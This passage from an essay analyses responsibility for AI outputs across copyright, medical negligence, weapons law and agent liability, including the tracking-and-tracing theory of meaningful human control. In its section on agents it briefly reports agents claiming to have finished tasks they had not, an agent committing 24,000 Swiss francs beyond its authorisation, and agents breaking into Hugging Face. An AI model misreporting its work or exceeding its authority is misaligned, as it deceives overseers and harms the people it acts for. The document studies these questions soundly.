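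Suppose the only change is that she runs an image search on every version before accepting it. The search does not determine any new feature of the picture, so it does not help her claim copyright in the United States. It also does not excuse the infringement, but it affects the damages. A search that finds nothing helps her, while publishing after a search has found the character could make her a wilful infringer.

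If the tool redraws the whole market after each prompt, her claim fails in the United States and weakens in China and the EU, because most of the final picture no longer comes from her earlier decisions. The results under section 9(3) and on infringement do not change.

In the last variation, the developer replaces the model a month after she finishes the picture. Any copyright she had arose when she made it, so replacing the model does not end it. However, she may no longer be able to regenerate the picture, and Chinese courts have counted that against claimants. If the new version filters out cartoon characters, the character's owner can cite the filter as evidence against the developer.

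### A doctor and a 20-second look

Software drafts a report on a chest scan, describing the lungs as clear. A radiologist employed by a hospital looks at the scan for 20 seconds, misses a tumour and signs the report. The patient's treatment starts eight months late.

The radiologist's signature makes the report his own, so he cannot defend himself by saying that the software chose the words. But the patient still has to prove that a reasonably competent radiologist would have looked longer, that a proper reading would have found the tumour, and that earlier treatment would have helped. If the tumour was too faint for any competent radiologist to see, his haste was careless but did not cause the harm.

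The hospital generally pays for his negligence, and may be negligent itself if it gave him so many scans that he could spend only 20 seconds on each.

The developer's liability does not depend on how long the radiologist looked. If the software first reached the EU market after 8 December 2026, the patient has to show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. One missed tumour does not prove this, since software that misses fewer tumours than good radiologists do may not be defective. If the software was defective, the radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. In the United States, the developer might rely on the learned-intermediary rule.

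The GDPR may also apply, because a 20-second look is probably too little human involvement to matter. A draft report is less clearly a decision, but after *SCHUFA* it might be one if the treating doctors rely strongly on it. If so, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice, because the report uses health data.

Like Mostafavi, who signed a brief containing ChatGPT's text, he answers for the draft without being its author under American copyright law.

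If he had read the scan twice over ten minutes and still missed the tumour, he would have a strong defence to the negligence claim, and the GDPR problem would largely disappear. The developer's liability and the copyright position would not change.

Unpredictability affects how carefully he has to read. Two programs might each miss 20 tumours in 1,000 scans. If one program's misses are all behind the heart, he can check that area and rely on the program elsewhere. If the other program's misses are scattered at random, he has to read every scan in full, and 20 seconds looks much more careless. The randomness does not help the developer, and a court may think the second program needed a stronger warning.

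If the vendor installed a new version overnight that misses small tumours the old one caught, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the software was sound when the hospital bought it. The radiologist has a stronger defence if the old version had worked well for him for months and nobody told him about the change. If the hospital's managers received notice of the update and did not pass it on, the patient has more reason to bring a claim against them.

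### A commander and a 40-minute search

A captain launches a loitering munition that will attack any vehicle matching the profile of a mobile rocket launcher. She limits it to a 40-minute search of a five-by-four-kilometre area where drone footage has shown no traffic. In the 31st minute, a drilling truck enters the area, and the munition destroys it, killing two workers.

Investigators would judge the launch by what she knew beforehand. She limited the target type, area and duration, and her information was recent, so the attack was probably lawful even though it killed the wrong people. Because she specified only a category of target, the weapon is a lethal autonomous weapon system under the UN's wording.

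She committed no crime, since she did not mean to hit civilians or know that she would. Her colonel is therefore not liable for her conduct under Article 28, which requires a crime by a subordinate. The state is responsible for her conduct, but the strike breaks international law only if the state's forces failed to take a feasible precaution.

Under the proposal of Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a commander could be criminally liable for using any weapon without meaningful human control, even if it caused no unlawful harm. The captain's guilt would depend on whether her three limits amounted to meaningful control, not on whether the munition hit a drilling truck or a real launcher.

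The munition's manufacturer, unlike the radiologist's software vendor, would probably face no claim in an American court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the dead sued companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The companies' control over the design did not matter, because the court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people armed forces direct force against in combat.

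The setting can matter more than the weapon. Human Rights Watch and IHRC quote a 2015 comment by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which says that law enforcement officials must remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release ...". A police commander who launched the same munition at a smuggler's lorry, with the same limits, would fail that standard.

If the captain now has a video link and a sergeant must approve each strike, the weapon is no longer a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the measures in the UN's draft no longer apply. But the general duty to verify targets becomes more demanding, because checking the truck is now feasible. If the sergeant approves a strike without looking at the video, it may be unlawful, although the same strike without a link was probably lawful. The added review is still better for the drilling crew if the sergeant looks.

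If nobody had tested the recognition software in a region full of drilling trucks, the captain could not anticipate what the weapon would hit. Launching it would probably be unlawful even if it circled for 40 minutes and hit nothing. Under product liability law, by contrast, nobody has a claim until someone is harmed.

Suppose instead that the supplier changed the recognition software the night before. The test results would describe a program that the munition no longer runs. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after such changes, and a captain who knew of the update could not fairly rely on the old error rates. An army therefore has reason to prevent its supplier from changing a weapon's software, whereas a hospital wants its vendor to keep fixing the software it uses.

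### Power, approval and chance

The tests differ most where the same fact matters under several of them. One such fact is a remote link that lets its holder change or stop a system. Having the link keeps a manufacturer liable for later defects even if it never uses it, but an unused link probably doesn't by itself make a state responsible for a rebel group's strikes. The captain must use her link if there is time.

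Approving an act after it happens has legal effects well beyond the professions. In agency law, a company that accepts a contract that an employee made without authority is bound by it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the US embassy in Tehran because its leaders had endorsed the militants' actions.

Approving an AI output does not make someone its author, because copyright binds people who never agreed to it. A company that accepts an unauthorised contract can enforce it, but only against someone who chose to make a deal.

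An AI system's unpredictability weakens the illustrator's copyright claim and makes little difference to the developer's liability. For the captain, launching despite it can itself be the breach. The timing of a test matters so much because unpredictability is a large part of what a commander can know about the risk before an attack, whereas a court ruling after an accident can examine what actually happened.

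### Do different purposes explain the differences?

The simplest explanation is that the tests serve different purposes. Smith distinguishes prospective responsibility (obligation) from retrospective responsibility (liability). The captain's limits on area and time fall under obligation, and the manufacturer's compensation falls under liability. Authorship is neither, because it is a right that other people must respect.

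This explains the contrast between the illustrator, the developer and the captain. It explains less well why Washington, Beijing and London disagree about the illustrator, since all three apply copyright law. It is plausible that their rules serve different purposes, as the Beijing judges wanted to encourage people to use new tools and the British subsection rewards whoever organises the making of a work. But we could explain any set of rules by inventing a separate purpose for each one.

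### The costs of getting it wrong

A better explanation for some of the differences is that mistakes vary in cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose five more minutes of checking costs £10, whoever does it. If it lets the radiologist catch one more tumour in every 500 reports, and each missed tumour causes a £50,000 loss, the check is worth £100 per report. If it saves the illustrator from one £5,000 infringement claim in every 2,000 pictures, it is worth £2.50 per picture, so the radiologist should spend the five minutes and the illustrator need not.

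A copyright office can correct a mistake by cancelling the registration, as happened with *Zarya of the Dawn*. A later review cannot undo deaths caused by an attack, which is a reason to require human control beforehand.

Irreversible harm cannot be the whole explanation, however, because cars also kill people. Firlej and Taeihagh compare Pentagon policy, which requires human judgement over the use of force, with the US Department of Transportation's AV 3.0 guidance, which no longer assumes that an automated vehicle needs a human in control. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a system, from indirect control, which is the degree of trust that its performance justifies. Human drivers cause many of the road deaths that automation might prevent, so requiring direct control could lead to more deaths. The same might be true of some weapons, and the harm caused by errors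 would then be a reason to rely on the machine.

Costs are also better at explaining how much care each person should take than what counts as authorship. Even if ten minutes of checking greatly reduced the risk that a picture would harm anyone, the checker would not have made the picture.

### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, offer an explanation from ethics. People can deserve blame for harm they caused unintentionally, through recklessness or negligence, but they deserve credit for something good only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. Generative AI makes good results easy to produce, so a user has to do more to earn credit for them, but carelessness is as blameworthy as before. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), co-author John Danaher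 quotes the paper as saying that society might justifiably hold people accountable for careless errors in generated text that harms others, even if they would deserve no credit for good text produced in the same way.

The radiologist fits this closely, because he did enough to deserve blame for a bad report, though too little to deserve credit for a good one.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested how far the public shares this view. In the summer of 2023 they ran an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had either written the post by hand, used a standard language model, or used a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful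 disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

The table shows how the average ratings differed when Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore.

| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
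| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (not significant) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (not significant) |

Credit fell in all three countries. Blame stayed about the same in two, as the theory predicts, but rose in the third, contrary to the theory. Blame was higher than credit even when Robin used no AI, so AI does not cause the whole asymmetry. However, the researchers warn that ratings on two different scales are hard to compare directly.

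Robin got most of the credit back by using the personalised model. Compared with the standard model, it raised credit by 14.3 points in the United Kingdom and 17.6 in both the United States and Singapore. In China the rise was 5.1 points and not significant. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame except in China, where Robin received 5.3 points more blame for using the personalised model. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes and experience.

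Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, found a similar effect for pictures in two studies with 774 British participants. People who believed that the AI had learned from the artist's own work gave the artist more credit, authorship and commercial rights for identical paintings, but did not like the paintings any better.

Earp and colleagues suggest that users of personalised models may therefore find it easier to claim intellectual property. American law gives this little support. A model may learn an artist's style from her earlier drawings, but copyright does not protect style, and the U.S. Copyright Office registers a person's own input only where it is perceptible in the output. Earp and colleagues also say that rights depend partly on labour, an idea the Supreme Court rejected for copyright in *Feist*. Moral credit and authorship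 overlap only in part, since a tourist can own the copyright in a snapshot taken in half a second without deserving much credit for it.

The experiments also provide less evidence about the illustrator than about the radiologist. Robin entered short prompts and skimmed the result, and participants were not asked about anyone who had refined a post through 300 instructions.

The standard for blame can also change. In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, about 1,800 participants in four experiments considered a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with a loan, usually a harmful one such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human member between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI system than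 when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human member. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy. They did not preregister the studies, and all four used bank loans.

If people generally reason this way, a jury might blame the radiologist more for a mistake he shared with software than for one he shared with a colleague. If the justification is that software has no will of its own, it would be hard to deny the illustrator any credit for what the software drew. The Beijing judges were at least consistent, since they treated the model's lack of will as a reason to call its user the author.

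A theory of credit and blame also doesn't explain several of the tests, which impose liability without requiring blame. A hospital that chose its staff well and gave them enough time still pays when one of them is careless, and a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if its engineers did nothing wrong.

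## Tracking and tracing: a proposed single notion of control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of control from the debate on free will to machines. The adapted theory is the strongest candidate for a single notion of control that could be the basis for responsibility in copyright, liability and weapons law.

### Guidance control

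In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an action even when they could not have acted differently, which is usually treated as an excuse. Suppose a scientist has secretly fitted a voter with a device that will make him vote for the governor if he starts to lean the other way. The voter chooses the governor for his own reasons, so the device never switches on. He is still responsible for his vote, even though he could not have voted differently.

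John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They concluded that responsibility requires guidance control but not the power to do otherwise, which they call regulative control. A person has guidance control when the process leading to the action is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

A process is moderately responsive if it regularly recognises reasons, including moral ones, and would lead to a different action in at least one situation where there was enough reason for it. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help lacks guidance control, because the fear stops them acting on a reason they fully accept. The process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. This requires them to believe, with evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them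 for this. Brainwashing rules out this kind of ownership, but someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin still has to answer for the result.

Employers are liable for their staff because they have regulative control, meaning the right to give orders even if they never use it. An illustrator who says she chose the colour of a lantern is claiming something closer to guidance control. The tracking and tracing theory therefore fits authorship and criminal guilt more naturally than it fits legal tests that unused power can satisfy.

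### Two conditions for machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, much as some philosophers of mind treat a notebook as part of its owner's memory. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

1. **Tracking.** The system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software and hardware separate people from its effects.
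2. **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

"System" here includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might therefore come under meaningful control if the city gave it a separate lane.

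Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would have happened if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs. It tracked the wrong feature, the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing assigns responsibility for an outcome based on earlier choices. For example, a drunk driver who can no longer steer is to blame because he chose to drink. With machines, the person responsible may be someone other than the operator, such as a designer who made it unduly hard for a pilot to check an aircraft's systems.

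### Degrees, designs and gaps

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, turned the two conditions into criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. They also ranked reasons by their closeness to a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is close, the plan to get home safely is further away, and traffic laws and social values are further still. Different parties typically hold these reasons, so a driver, a company and a state can all have some control over the same car.

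They applied the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had missed. The car tracked the driver's closest reasons, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. It did not track his more distant reason, to arrive alive. After he ignored several requests to take the wheel, the car could have gradually slowed and stopped in the emergency lane.

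Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the tracking and tracing conditions into four design properties in *Meaningful human control* (2021). Developers should define the morally significant situations in which a system may operate and keep it within them. People and machines need compatible pictures of the task and of each other. Those who bear responsibility need the ability and authority to act on it. The machine's actions should be linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

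Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, then argued that the "responsibility gap" is really four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI |
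| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | An agency that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

Matthias's original argument covered only gaps in culpability, which he attributed to machine learning. Large bureaucracies can create the same gaps without AI, because many people each contribute a little to the result.

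Tracking widens the search for responsible people. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over Elaine Herzberg's death, but the car was on the road because Uber wanted to test unfinished features there and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would give Uber and Arizona some provisional moral blame and require them to explain their choices. Tracing guards against scapegoating, because a driver who lacks the training or capacity to supervise a car cannot fairly be given all the blame.

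They argue that new liability rules would not close all four gaps. A rich company can treat compensation as a cost of business, and the rules do not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. That is a good reason to want more than compensation, but it also means that the theory gives a court no rule for deciding who should pay.

### The argument for a single notion

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven always meant their theory to apply beyond weapons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that researchers have applied it to surgical robots, smart homes and medical diagnosis, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) extends it to scientific research. An argument that it could ground responsibility in copyright, liability and weapons law would run like this:

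1. People are responsible for a result only if they had guidance control over the process that produced it.
2. An AI system can be part of such a process.
3. When it is, tracking and tracing determine whether anyone has guidance control.
4. Authorship, liability for harm and guilt for an unlawful attack are all kinds of responsibility for a result.
5. Tracking and tracing therefore determine, in all three fields, whether anyone is responsible for an AI output.

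The argument has some appeal because it could explain why the law's answers differ. The relevant reasons might be the illustrator's wishes in copyright, public safety in product liability, and the rules on distinction and proportionality in war.

The second premise is plausible for a tool that someone picks up and directs. It is harder to accept for a radiologist whose hospital installed the software, since the radiologist may never have taken responsibility for relying on it.

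The third premise goes further than its source. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the conditions necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour, and they do not show that meeting both makes any particular person responsible. If the conditions are only necessary, they can be used to show that nobody is in control, but not to identify who is responsible.

The fourth premise is false as it stands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that strict liability and some other forms of legal responsibility require only fairly simple causal control. A defender could save the argument by limiting it to moral responsibility and treating strict liability as a way of sharing out costs, but the argument would then no longer cover most of product liability or an employer's liability for its staff.

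### An image, a product and a weapon

The illustrator who refined her night market picture with 300 prompts does well on tracking. If she had wanted a blue lantern instead of a red one, the lantern would be blue. For a user who typed only "night market", the subject of the picture depended on what the user wanted, but the details of any lantern did not. Tracking can therefore separate the features a user controlled from those the user did not, much as the U.S. Copyright Office tries to do.

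Tracing fits copyright less well. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a proposal for research written with AI, treats tracing as the decisive condition. The person directing the AI must have understood the text and endorse it as their own intellectual contribution, and the main evidence is a record of the process. This is a sensible standard for scholarship, and it resembles a lawyer's duty to the court. In copyright it would bring back authorship by adoption, because a user could study the first picture a system produced, understand it, endorse it and so count as its author.

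Tracking can also count too many people as authors. A patron may decide the pose, clothes and background of a portrait, so that the picture closely follows the patron's reasons, but normally only the painter is the author.

In product liability, tracking is close to the legal concept of a defect. The insulin app whose developer switched to a cheaper model stopped adjusting its doses properly for some meals, so it no longer tracked the user's reason for relying on it. In the Tesla case, a car designed to stop in the emergency lane is the kind of reasonable alternative design an American claimant would look for.

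The theory and the law give different results for a well-run process that occasionally fails. A bottling plant with excellent machines, and managers who understand and accept responsibility for them, may still produce one exploding bottle in a million. The plant probably meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, but the manufacturer is still liable.

In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two weapons examples, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. They think both conditions hold, because the weapon follows her reasons and she understands what she is doing. The attack is unlawful and she is culpable. Meaningful human control in their sense therefore makes it possible to blame her but does not make the attack acceptable.

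In the other example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The tracing condition is not met, since no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A court would probably find no war crime here either, though the state might still have to make reparation.

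Tracing is most useful in cases like this second example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an official targeting procedure may ask more of a commander than a person can do, so following it may not give the commander enough control, though many armies would say it does. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to assess before each use of the weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They recommend better training and a weapon that commanders can realistically understand, which is more practical than simply telling commanders to be accountable.

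### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human. These reasons may belong to an operator, a designer, a legislator or someone else, and they may be bad. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes that tracking is not neutral about values, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. For example, a passenger may want a self-driving car to speed while the law forbids it. The scale of closeness helps to list such reasons, but not to decide which should take priority.

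In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp proposes a partial answer, that a system should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not whatever happens to motivate the user. This creates a difficulty for the theory, because on many consequentialist views a good reason is a reason for everybody. A car that spares a pedestrian would then track a reason that everyone shares, so it could satisfy the tracking condition perfectly without this showing who is responsible for the car.

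Kozlovski adds that tracking good reasons is sometimes a mistake. A car that followed only good reasons might refuse to help its owner drive over a neighbour's flower bed, which seems sensible. It might also refuse to take a gambler to a casino, but it is much less clear that it should. Motives matter even less in copyright, where a caricature drawn out of spite is as protected as any other.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer Veluwenkamp by tying reasons to roles. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but a research leader has a particular duty to protect her colleagues' unpublished work. If her AI system tracks that duty, it tracks her reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where one person has a clear role. It would work for the captain or the radiologist, but it is less useful for the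 illustrator, because no professional role determines what colour a lantern should be.

### How much must anyone understand?

If tracing required a full understanding of a modern language model, nobody would meet the requirement, not even the model's developers. Kozlovski says the required level of understanding is deliberately vague so that the theory can suit different settings.

He uses the example of Herbert, a hiring executive who rejects a candidate named April because an accredited system recommended against her. The system gives no reasons and is biased against Black women, though Herbert justifiably believes that it is not. Herbert does not deserve blame, cannot explain the rejection beyond saying that he followed the system, and has not shown himself to be a racist. His employer may still be liable for discrimination.

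Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that tracing always requires an explainable system. A commander or a car company's manager who knowingly deploys a machine that nobody can predict is culpable for that decision, like the person who tosses a coin. This answer is convincing for people who know about the danger, but it lowers the standard a great deal. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot knows that it sometimes invents facts, so if a general awareness of unpredictability is enough, nearly every user meets the tracing condition. The condition is useful only with a standard between knowing that a system can fail and knowing why it failed, such as knowing how often and in what circumstances it fails. Herbert would then need test results for different groups of applicants, which his company could have demanded from the vendor.

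### From a degree to a verdict

A court must give a yes-or-no answer on whether an illustrator owns the copyright in an image or a developer owes damages, but tracking and tracing come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They would expect a care robot to respond more reliably to a user's distress than a shop robot would.

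Treating control as a matter of degree is no reason to reject the theory, because legal standards such as reasonable care also come in degrees and juries can divide blame by percentages. The difficulty is deciding how much control is enough. Suppose an image editor carries out 95 of every 100 instructions and a munition picks a lawful target 95 times in 100. An illustrator using the editor has a strong claim to the features she specified, but a commander could hardly justify sending the munition over a town. The threshold depends on the harm the errors cause and the purpose of each rule, and the theory supplies neither.

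It is also not obvious who should choose the threshold. Simpson and Müller, who compared weapons to bridges, would blame nobody for a failure within a justified tolerance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that this leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion. In England, since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject a medical practice that has no logical basis, even if respectable doctors follow it.

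### Choices that reasons do not settle

Some choices have no best option. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, which it usually would not. Kozlovski considers three ways to develop tracking: following only good reasons, limiting the situations in which a system operates, and ranking reasons by closeness. He finds that none of them determines what a system should do when the reasons do not settle the choice.

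Pictures are full of such choices, though his examples are not about art. When officials at the U.S. Copyright Office asked Gemini for a cat in a robe, they did not mention its colour. If they had no reason to prefer a ginger cat to a grey one, either would fit their reasons perfectly. But the system chose the colour, so under the Office's rule the user does not own it. Tracking cannot distinguish a person who makes an arbitrary choice from a person who leaves it to the machine.

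A defender of tracking can reply that "reasons" in this literature is a loose term that also covers goals, intentions and preferences. A bare decision to have a ginger cat then counts as a reason, and the picture tracks it if a different decision would have produced a different cat. Tracking then works as a test of authorship, but applying it only means asking whether the person decided the feature, which copyright offices were already doing.

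The same problem arises in war, where a soldier may lawfully spare an enemy fighter whom a machine would always shoot. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when reasons do not settle which option to choose, people shape who they are by committing to one. If she is right, there is some value in a person making the choice even when a machine could not choose wrongly.

### AI agents

An AI agent makes the theory harder to apply because it may take thousands of small steps that nobody reviews. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent answers her email and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal of a meeting has a good local reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people the agent turns away are students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent tracks her close reasons but not her commitment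 to teaching.

Approving every email would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues would have her write a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the circumstances in which it must hand a decision back. She then reviews the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda. She would probably not think of a rule that students always get a meeting within a week until she saw the first week's record.

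This resembles the captain's limits on area and time, and it gives the agent something definite to track. It also depends on accurate records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. If developers cannot make an agent that follows its agenda and lets people inspect what it did, Baum and colleagues would postpone using agents for high-risk work. They also admit that an agenda can become paperwork that gives only the appearance of control.

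Suppose the research leader writes a careful agenda and checks the records, and the agent still leaks a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues say she owes the manuscript's author an explanation, though not necessarily an admission of fault, because protecting the manuscript was part of her role and she had an earlier chance to take precautions. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, its provider must answer for the leak, and she and the provider may both have to answer in full for the same harm.

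That result is fair, but it no longer rests on control over the output. She has to answer for the leak because of her role and her earlier opportunity, even though she could neither predict nor stop it. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) also moves away from a single idea. He considers the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two, which he calls epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

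Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with one another, groups of people who share the supervision, and cases where an institution is in charge. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a company was running them.

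## Responsibility without control

The research leader whose agent leaks a manuscript is held responsible even though she could neither predict nor stop the leak. If that is fair, control over the output may be the wrong basis for responsibility. Several lawyers have proposed alternatives.

### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang wrote in 2025 that the law "may need" to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. By 2026 they thought that only this principle, which they call functional equivalence, could keep the law workable. Their argument runs like this:

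1. An AI agent's behaviour is partly random, depends on its earlier exchanges with the user, and adapts to the user's preferences without instruction.
2. The user also adapts to the agent, so after many exchanges nobody can reliably say which of them contributed a given element.
3. Tests of authorship and fault that require separating the two contributions therefore fail.
4. A special rule for inseparable cases would not help, because courts would first have to decide which cases are inseparable, and would do so inconsistently.
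5. Where reasonable records do not settle the origin, the law should therefore treat the two contributions as equivalent.

In copyright, the law would presume that whoever orchestrated the work is its author. The applicant would have to identify that person, keep records of prompts, edits and model versions, and certify that a person had approved the final work. An opponent could rebut the presumption with clear evidence that the system worked without meaningful human orchestration.

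Mukherjee and Chang suggest strict liability for harm caused by developers in dangerous fields, and enterprise liability for the organisations that deploy the systems. Enterprise liability makes a business bear the losses its activity typically causes, whether or not it was careless. Firms that had tested and monitored their systems well would pay less. A no-fault fund would compensate victims of common but smaller harms, as a US programme does for vaccine injuries.

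### Is the entanglement real?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Mukherjee and Chang support with examples, not measurements. They suggest that researchers could estimate statistically how much of a work the human's prompts explain, which concedes that the human's contribution may be partly separable from the AI's. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also propose that courts trace fault by mapping how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, and then divide the blame among the people and companies. Courts would treat a system's reward function as evidence of what its developers intended, its own risk warnings as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how careful they were.

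The two articles are compatible if decisions are easier to trace than ideas. It may be impossible to tell whether the theme of a report came from the user or the agent, but a company's records can show who removed a spending limit. The difficulty of separating the user's contribution from the agent's is then mainly a problem for copyright. Even there it is smaller than it appears, because copyright does not protect ideas or style. A novelist who borrows a plot twist from an editor still owns the sentences she writes. The difficult case for copyright is a passage that the user and the agent have both rewritten many times.

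Some of their examples are also easier to untangle than they suggest. They call the causes of Elaine Herzberg's death inextricable, but the investigators separately listed the driver's inattention, the software's failure to classify a pedestrian and Uber's poor risk assessment. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government issued more than 400,000 unlawful welfare debts, and officials could not reconstruct how particular debts arose. But the reason the scheme was unlawful is known. The government had estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, a method that identifiable officials and ministers had adopted.

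Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) uses logs to answer a narrower question than where an idea came from. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao would have a court find the step in the log at which the agent went beyond what Heyneman had authorised, and ask whether he had controlled or knowingly approved that step. If not, the loss could fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent commit large sums without confirmation. Yao models this on the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor for a result is not usually liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would also count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled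 them.

The fourth step of functional equivalence creates a problem, because the presumption of authorship applies only where reasonable records fail to settle the origin. An examiner would still have to decide which works are inseparable. The rule could also favor writers whose work is harder to separate from the agent's. A writer whose log shows that the agent wrote chapter three would lose the rights to that chapter, while a writer with an equally complete log of a more tangled process would have rights to the whole book.

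### One principle or two?

If the law counts the agent's contribution as the user's, the user gets the copyright. The same reasoning would make the user pay for any harm the agent caused, which would recreate the moral crumple zone that Mukherjee and Chang want to abolish. For harm they therefore use a different principle, that the party best placed to manage the risk beforehand should pay. A freelance journalist could then own the copyright in an agent's report while the developer paid for the libel in it.

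Different rules for credit and blame can be justified, but Mukherjee and Chang would struggle to defend them consistently. They reject a special new right in AI outputs because it would separate rights from responsibility, yet their own remedy does the same whenever the user and the enterprise are different parties. This objection does not apply when one company both deploys the agent and directs its work.

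Beckers and Teubner's *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021) recommends three regimes instead of a single principle: vicarious liability for autonomous software agents, enterprise liability for inseparable human-AI interactions, and collective funds for interconnected systems. Their *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* illustrates inseparable interactions with journalists who use software to search a huge set of documents about tax. Courts would have to sort cases into the three kinds, but the scheme at least does not derive copyright and compensation from the same principle.

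### Risky agents without intentions

American law often makes liability depend on the defendant's state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Software has no state of mind, so a publisher that replaced its writers with a chatbot might escape liability.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI programs by objective standards, so that nobody could get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. The law would either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it. Those people would bear the liability. A bank that replaced its clerks with a chatbot, for example, would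 be judged as strictly as before.

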